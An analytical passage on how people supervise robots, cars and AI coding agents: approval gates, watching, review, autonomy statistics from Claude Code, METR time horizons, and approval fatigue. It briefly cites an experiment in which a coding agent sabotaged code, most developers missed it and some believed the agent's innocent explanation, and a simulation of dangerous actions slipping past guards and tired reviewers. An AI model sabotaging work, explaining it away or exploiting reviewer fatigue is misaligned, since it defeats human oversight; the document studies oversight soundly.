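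Trust ratings can't show whether supervisors look at the right machine at the right time. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes earlier studies in which supervisors received a robot's reports of its confidence in its own abilities. Their trust rose only slightly. According to the paper, this suggests that they had adjusted their expectations to the robot's real abilities. The small rise could also mean that they paid little attention to the reports.

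*Uncertainty on Display* (2025), a paper on pedestrians and autonomous vehicles, notes that uncertainty information can add to people's workload. It also cites evidence that showing drivers a system's low confidence reduces their trust and makes the system less usable. Lower trust is a drawback only if the car is more reliable than the display implies. If the car is likely to misread the road, a driver who trusts it less and watches more closely is using the display properly.

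A display can also make people confident in a mistake. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) compared ways of showing how much a robot can see. People who misjudged the robot's field of view with one design rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.25 to 5.57 for those who misjudged it with two other designs or with no indicator. These averages cover only the people who made mistakes, so they may rest on few answers.

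The 2026 driving study *From Awareness to Intent*, by Wang, He and colleagues, tested 48 drivers in a simulator where the car failed six times without alerting them. Some drivers had a windscreen display that drew boxes around the objects the car had detected. Others saw the car's planned path, both, or neither. During a failure, the display might show no box around a pedestrian, or show a path that ran straight into the pedestrian.

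Boxes around detected objects increased drivers' awareness of the situation most, while showing the planned path increased trust most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by increasing awareness. If so, a manufacturer that chose the display with the highest trust ratings would not get the safest one. But the drivers rated their own awareness, and the researchers divided them among eight combinations of display and lighting, so each group was small.

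Such a display makes a glance at the road more informative, but a driver reading a phone will notice neither the pedestrian nor the missing box.

### Practice with planted failures

An organisation can plant failures to test whether supervisors detect them when they look at a machine. For the inspection robot, it could replay old camera images of a stuck robot and count how often a supervisor notices. Ordinary records can't provide this figure if nobody ever learns of the failures that supervisors missed when they looked.

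The result can change how often a supervisor needs to check. A supervisor who caught only half of the planted failures at a first look would need to check every 11.5 minutes, as calculated earlier. The estimate would be rough, since catching ten out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate of about 27% to 73%. If the supervisor kept missing the same kind of failure, they would need a different kind of check.

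Planted failures also give supervisors something to find. If a robot fails once in 80,000 minutes and its supervisor checks it at the best interval of 200 minutes, one check in 400 finds a failure. Planting a failure every 2,000 minutes would raise that to about one in ten. Supervisors should know roughly how many failures are planted, or they will think the robot is less reliable than it is. This mistake does little harm if few failures are planted. Doubling the apparent failure rate of the original inspection robot would shorten the checking interval from 20 minutes to 14 and raise the total cost by 6%.

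In flight experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people with variable automation caught more of its failures, which indirectly supports planting failures. But those failures were real and happened several times every ten minutes throughout the experiment. The result doesn't show that a training session with planted failures would keep someone alert months later, or that rare planted failures would be enough.

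### Driver monitoring

Driver monitoring acts directly on how long a driver goes between looks. A camera or steering-wheel sensor detects signs of inattention, and the car warns the driver, regardless of how reliable the driver thinks the car is. It could therefore help both a driver who overtrusts the car and one who is merely distracted.

However, a system that monitors a driver's attention has to measure the right thing. A steering-wheel sensor can't detect whether a driver with both hands on the wheel is reading a phone. A camera can track the driver's eyes, but people sometimes look at a hazard without noticing it.

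If the system waits a long time to warn a driver who has looked away, the car travels far in the meantime, and drivers might feel free to look away until the warning comes. A shorter delay would produce more warnings for harmless glances at a mirror or the speedometer, and drivers might start to ignore the warnings.

The NTSB's finding about Ford's monitoring is good evidence that a car can meet a manufacturer's standard and still leave its driver inattentive, but it can't show how many other crashes the same system prevented. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar drivers with and without monitoring, recording how long they look away and how often they respond to hazards the car misses.

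The supervisor of an inspection robot could have a simpler version, a reminder after 20 minutes without a check. If each reminder led to a proper look, it would reduce the cost from 0.2125 to 0.10 for someone who had been checking every 80 minutes. A supervisor who only dismissed the reminder would leave the robot unchecked for as long as before, but the log would show a check every 20 minutes.

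## Supervising AI software agents

A software agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. As with a robot, its supervisor must decide how long to leave it alone, but can also make it stop and wait for consent at points called approval gates. The supervisor can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt when necessary, or review the finished work.

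### What each kind of supervision can prevent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent is about to delete a folder that holds the only copy of some customer records. An approval gate lets the developer refuse the deletion. A developer who is only watching would have to read the command and stop it in the moment it takes to run. A review afterward may reveal the deletion, but only once the records are lost for good.

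Approval gates work less well against mistakes that no single action reveals. An agent that has misunderstood its task may take 50 harmless steps towards building the wrong program. Someone watching could notice after ten steps and save the time the other 40 would take. A reviewer would notice later but could still prevent the program from being used.

| | When the person looks | Harm it can prevent | Harm it can miss |
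|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Before the action | Damage from a single action, even if irreversible | Mistakes that build up over many harmless actions |
| Watching and interrupting | While the agent works | Wasted work, and damage that builds up gradually | Damage from one quick action |
| Reviewing finished work | After the agent stops | Use of faulty work | Damage the agent has already done |

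Review also covers only what the agent delivers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that running a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished code. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it runs, because reviewing its output doesn't reliably catch errors. That conclusion is too strong for an agent that works on a copy of the files and has no network access, because it can do little harm outside its own work, which a reviewer can still reject.

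Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on the agent's surroundings. If the customer records are also in a backup, the only loss from deleting the folder is the time needed to restore it. But a backup cannot undo emailing a customer or sending a password to a stranger.

Mistakes are also harder to correct with approval than with regular checking. A supervisor who overlooks a stuck robot can still notice it at the next check, but one who wrongly approves an irreversible deletion cannot correct the mistake later.

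Limits that a developer sets in advance can make some approvals unnecessary. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others relied on the default settings. A ban needs no attention once it is in place, but it covers only the harms the developer thought of.

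Interruption can also involve the whole organisation. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing a long-running internal model and restoring it with monitoring.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750.

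More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, when it has a question or when the user interrupts it.

Anthropic suggests that people move from approving actions to watching for trouble. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. People who have turned approvals off have to step in while the agent is working. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, not per minute. If experienced users' turns lasted nearly twice as long, they could interrupt almost twice as large a share of them without stepping in any more often per minute.

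The comparison may partly reflect who the experienced users are. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions changed as the number of users doubled, and that people returned from their holidays to more narrowly defined work. The growth in autonomy therefore appeared in the most extreme uses rather than in typical ones.

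Turn length is a form of activity time, not neglect time, so a 45-minute turn doesn't show whether the user watched the agent throughout or did something else.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue by themselves, so an interruption does not always indicate a fault or distrust.

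Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like a robot's requests for help, these questions can spare the user from watching, but only if the agent asks when it needs help. Anthropic concedes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Why METR's time horizon is not a neglect time

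Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts the longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, for reasons that also prevent a supervisor from using METR's figure to decide how long to leave an agent alone.

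METR times people on a large set of tasks and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's success rate is generally lower on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this relation to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the model succeeds on half of the tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, whereas neglect time measures how long a machine performs acceptably. If an agent needs 20 minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, a supervisor who left for five hours would return to an agent that had been idle for most of that time. The agent would also fail half of such tasks, which few supervisors would accept. A horizon at a higher success rate would be shorter but still measured in human working time.

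METR's time horizon also doesn't show when a failure happens. An agent can fail early by misreading the instructions or late by running out of ideas. The square-root rule for choosing a checking interval requires the failure rate and how much is lost while a failure goes unnoticed, and the horizon provides neither. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences, while a developer's agent may stop to ask questions or damage something.

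In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that these capabilities have also become harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker where the work required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

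The exact values are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, turning 16 hours into about 7 or 37.

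The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

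### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Without the comparison with METR, Anthropic's case for an overhang depends on its own usage data. The company argues that if capability alone determined how long Claude Code ran, the longest turns would have jumped with each new model. But they grew smoothly, which suggests that models could already have worked for longer than people let them. However, users may also have found more ambitious tasks, and the product was improving, so the smooth growth shows only that something besides the model mattered.

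Anthropic's other evidence comes from its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The extra freedom apparently did no harm. However, the figures would be the same if there had been no earlier overhang and the agent had improved, giving people fewer reasons to step in.

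Many turns end because the agent has finished the work, so a short turn doesn't show that the user withheld autonomy. For example, a user who asks for a one-line correction and gets it in 45 seconds has given the agent all the time it needed.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests with a clear right answer overstate what AI can do in messy real work. He cites data from OpenAI's own use of AI, in which the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, part of the supposed overhang is due to the agents' limits rather than their users' caution.

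The data also come from Anthropic itself, and outsiders can't check them. Privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the sessions directly, so they had Claude classify them. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits if customers believe they could safely use it more. These are reasons to want independent replication, though not evidence that the figures are wrong.

Most importantly, the data don't show whether users interrupted agents at the right moments. Users were supervising about as closely as they should if most interruptions prevented a serious mistake, but too closely if most stopped an agent that would have succeeded. Jiang and colleagues used simulation to answer this question for their robot.

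The same test should be easier to run with software. A company could save the state of the agent and its files at each interruption, let a copy continue in an isolated environment, and compare the two results. Until someone does this, the overhang is a reasonable hypothesis for some users and tasks, but Anthropic's figures can't show how large it is.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

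Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. The most common safeguard, which 63% reported using, was to require approval or a warning before risky actions. But 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

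Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't much more careful with their agents' actions. Of the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

The 61% may be less worrying than it sounds. It would include a developer who always reads deletion commands but approves web searches without checking them, which may be a sensible way to divide attention. Wu and colleagues accept that quick approval can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. The answers on sensitive files are harder to defend, although a developer may know that the file holds only test data.

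Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than the rest for six of the seven types of action. So people don't seem to approve actions more carefully when the stakes are higher, which they would do if they followed Carbonell's model of risk. But they may protect themselves in ways the survey's main comparisons didn't measure.

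Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that developers replace approval with watching. In the survey, 57% said that they watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while only 34% reported intervening because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching works well for the first problem, but it is a poor substitute for requiring approval when a single command can do the damage.

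The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier rarely watched their agents. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who did only skimmed it. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to watch, and concentrated on reviewing the result. The two studies may disagree because agents had taken on longer work by 2026, or because the 17 interviewees and the survey volunteers were different kinds of people.

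In the interviews, the stakes influenced how closely developers reviewed an agent's work. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Both choices make sense, since a fault in a prototype usually does little harm.

The survey suggests that habits vary more between developers than between activities. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation was not explained by either. If an organisation leaves the settings to individuals, agents doing similar work will therefore probably be supervised very differently.

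All these figures are self-reported. The researchers also discarded about two thirds of the social media and referral responses that had passed their first checks, mostly because people had finished too quickly. This was a sensible precaution against careless and automated answers, but it may have removed some honest ones.

### Supervising several agents at once

Developers often start a second agent while they wait for the first. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly did this, most of whom ran two to four agents at a time. They had trouble remembering what they had told each agent, and sometimes found that one had been waiting for an answer to a question nobody had seen. The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had a similar problem.

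ParallelPilot is a tool meant to reduce such delays. It works out which tasks depend on one another and proposes an order for them. It then keeps a log of each agent's work and shows all the agents on one screen, where an agent that needs an answer turns yellow and blinks.

The researchers tested ParallelPilot on 16 developers at their own company. Each had two 20-minute sessions, one with ParallelPilot and one without, and directed agents to complete six written requests for changes to an app. The order of the two conditions, and which app was used in each, varied between participants. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 still considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced.

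| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Requests completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of keeping track of agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing that an agent had finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

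Participants worked 63% faster with ParallelPilot and used about one more agent at their busiest. The differences in the last two rows weren't significant. The tool helped people notice which agent needed attention, but they didn't feel better able to correct it.

The increase from 2.31 agents to 3.25 is weak evidence of how many agents a person can supervise. Each set of six requests included two that changed the same file and two that had to be done in order, so at most four could run at once without one conflicting with or waiting for another. Participants using ParallelPilot were close to that limit. Olsen and Wood's early trials had the same problem of task saturation. Both figures are also peaks, which may last only a moment, so they don't measure fan-out.

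ParallelPilot combined planning advice, logs and a status display, so the experiment can't show which helped. The planning advice may explain much of the gain in speed, because it identified which requests to run together. The status display is the more likely reason people noticed idle agents sooner.

More seriously, neither condition required participants to review the code or combine the agents' changes. This kept the test short and focused on coordination but left out a large part of a developer's work. A supervisor who has to check each result before using it may gain much less than 63%.

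### When review becomes the bottleneck

In July 2026, He and colleagues identified review as a bottleneck in work with agents. Long and colleagues cite figures that make this plausible. Coding agents generate about 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3, so a minute of an agent's continuous output takes six to nine minutes to read. If the supervisor had to read all of it, fan-out would be well below one.

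Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output, since much of it is a record of intermediate steps. An agent also spends some of its time waiting for tests to run. But reviewing the finished code is still a burden. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produced, and about half had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

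Reviewing one change may also take several rounds. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt they had to reread all the code after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. They also reviewed an agent's code more slowly than their own, since they hadn't worked out the solution themselves.

If agents produce changes faster than people can review them, adding agents only lengthens the queue. Suppose a developer can review 12 changes a day and the agents produce 10. If the agents' output rose by 63%, to about 16 changes a day, the backlog would grow by about four a day. The developer would then have to stop some agents, spend less time on each change or get someone else to help.

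Many developers take shortcuts to save time on each change. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some assumed an agent had followed its stated plan, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Both shortcuts can work for a while, but an agent may depart from its plan, and tests reveal only the faults their author thought to look for. In the survey, half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

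Developers can also miss problems when they read an agent's code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason for failure was minimal review, but some developers believed the agent's innocent explanation of the code.

Counts of agents can hide this problem. Sumner's July 2026 account describes one engineer supervising about 50 workflows. If all 50 ran at once and the engineer divided time equally among them, each would get 72 seconds of attention per hour. That could be plenty for a workflow that runs for hours and produces a result that software can check, but it would be far too little for reading a large change to a program. The ratio is therefore as hard to interpret as Waymo's.

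### How more approval requests can reduce safety

Requiring approval for every action gives a person the chance to stop each mistake, but this works only if the person reads the requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests lead to approval fatigue.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At one approval request a minute, a user would receive 1,200 a week. In its February study, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public developer interface were irreversible. At that rate, about ten of the weekly requests would be for actions that couldn't be undone. The 0.8% estimate depends on Claude's own classifications and covers many kinds of work besides coding, but a user who approved every action would still spend most of the effort on harmless requests. The complacency experiments suggest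 that people who have other work to do may then miss the few requests that matter.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a simulation to show how extra review requests could make a system less safe. A software guard scored the risk of 125 agent actions, allowed those below a threshold, and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judged the first 25 actions perfectly, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

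A dangerous action could get through because the guard allowed it or because the reviewer approved it by mistake. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduced the first kind of error but increased the second. At the best setting, the guard sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of dangerous actions got through. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through.

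Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people. The result depends on that assumption, because a perfectly reliable reviewer who saw every action would have stopped all the dangerous ones. The simulated reviewer also never recovered, as a real person might after a break. About two thirds of the actions counted as dangerous, far more than a developer would normally meet. The percentages therefore don't show how well a real approval gate performs. The simulation does show that if attention declines steeply enough, a person who sees fewer requests can stop more of the dangerous actions.

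The survey by Wu and colleagues offers weak support from real users. Respondents who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The requests may have worn them out, or people under pressure at work may be more likely to report both problems. An experiment that varied the number of requests and planted a few dangerous ones among them could distinguish between these explanations.

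Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since such rules would make its product less convenient. But the programmer Simon Willison also writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't lead to safe behaviour.

One alternative, recommended by Wu and colleagues, is to require approval only for actions that are risky or hard to undo, and to show a preview of what each action will change. In their survey, developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action without close review. That may be because they had something concrete to check, or because they were more careful in general.

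With fewer requests, people could give each one more attention, but the software would have to decide which actions need a person's consent. Willison thinks Claude Code's automatic mode is better than constant requests, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. If the software mistook the folder of customer records for temporary files, it would delete them without asking, and even an attentive developer would have no chance to refuse.
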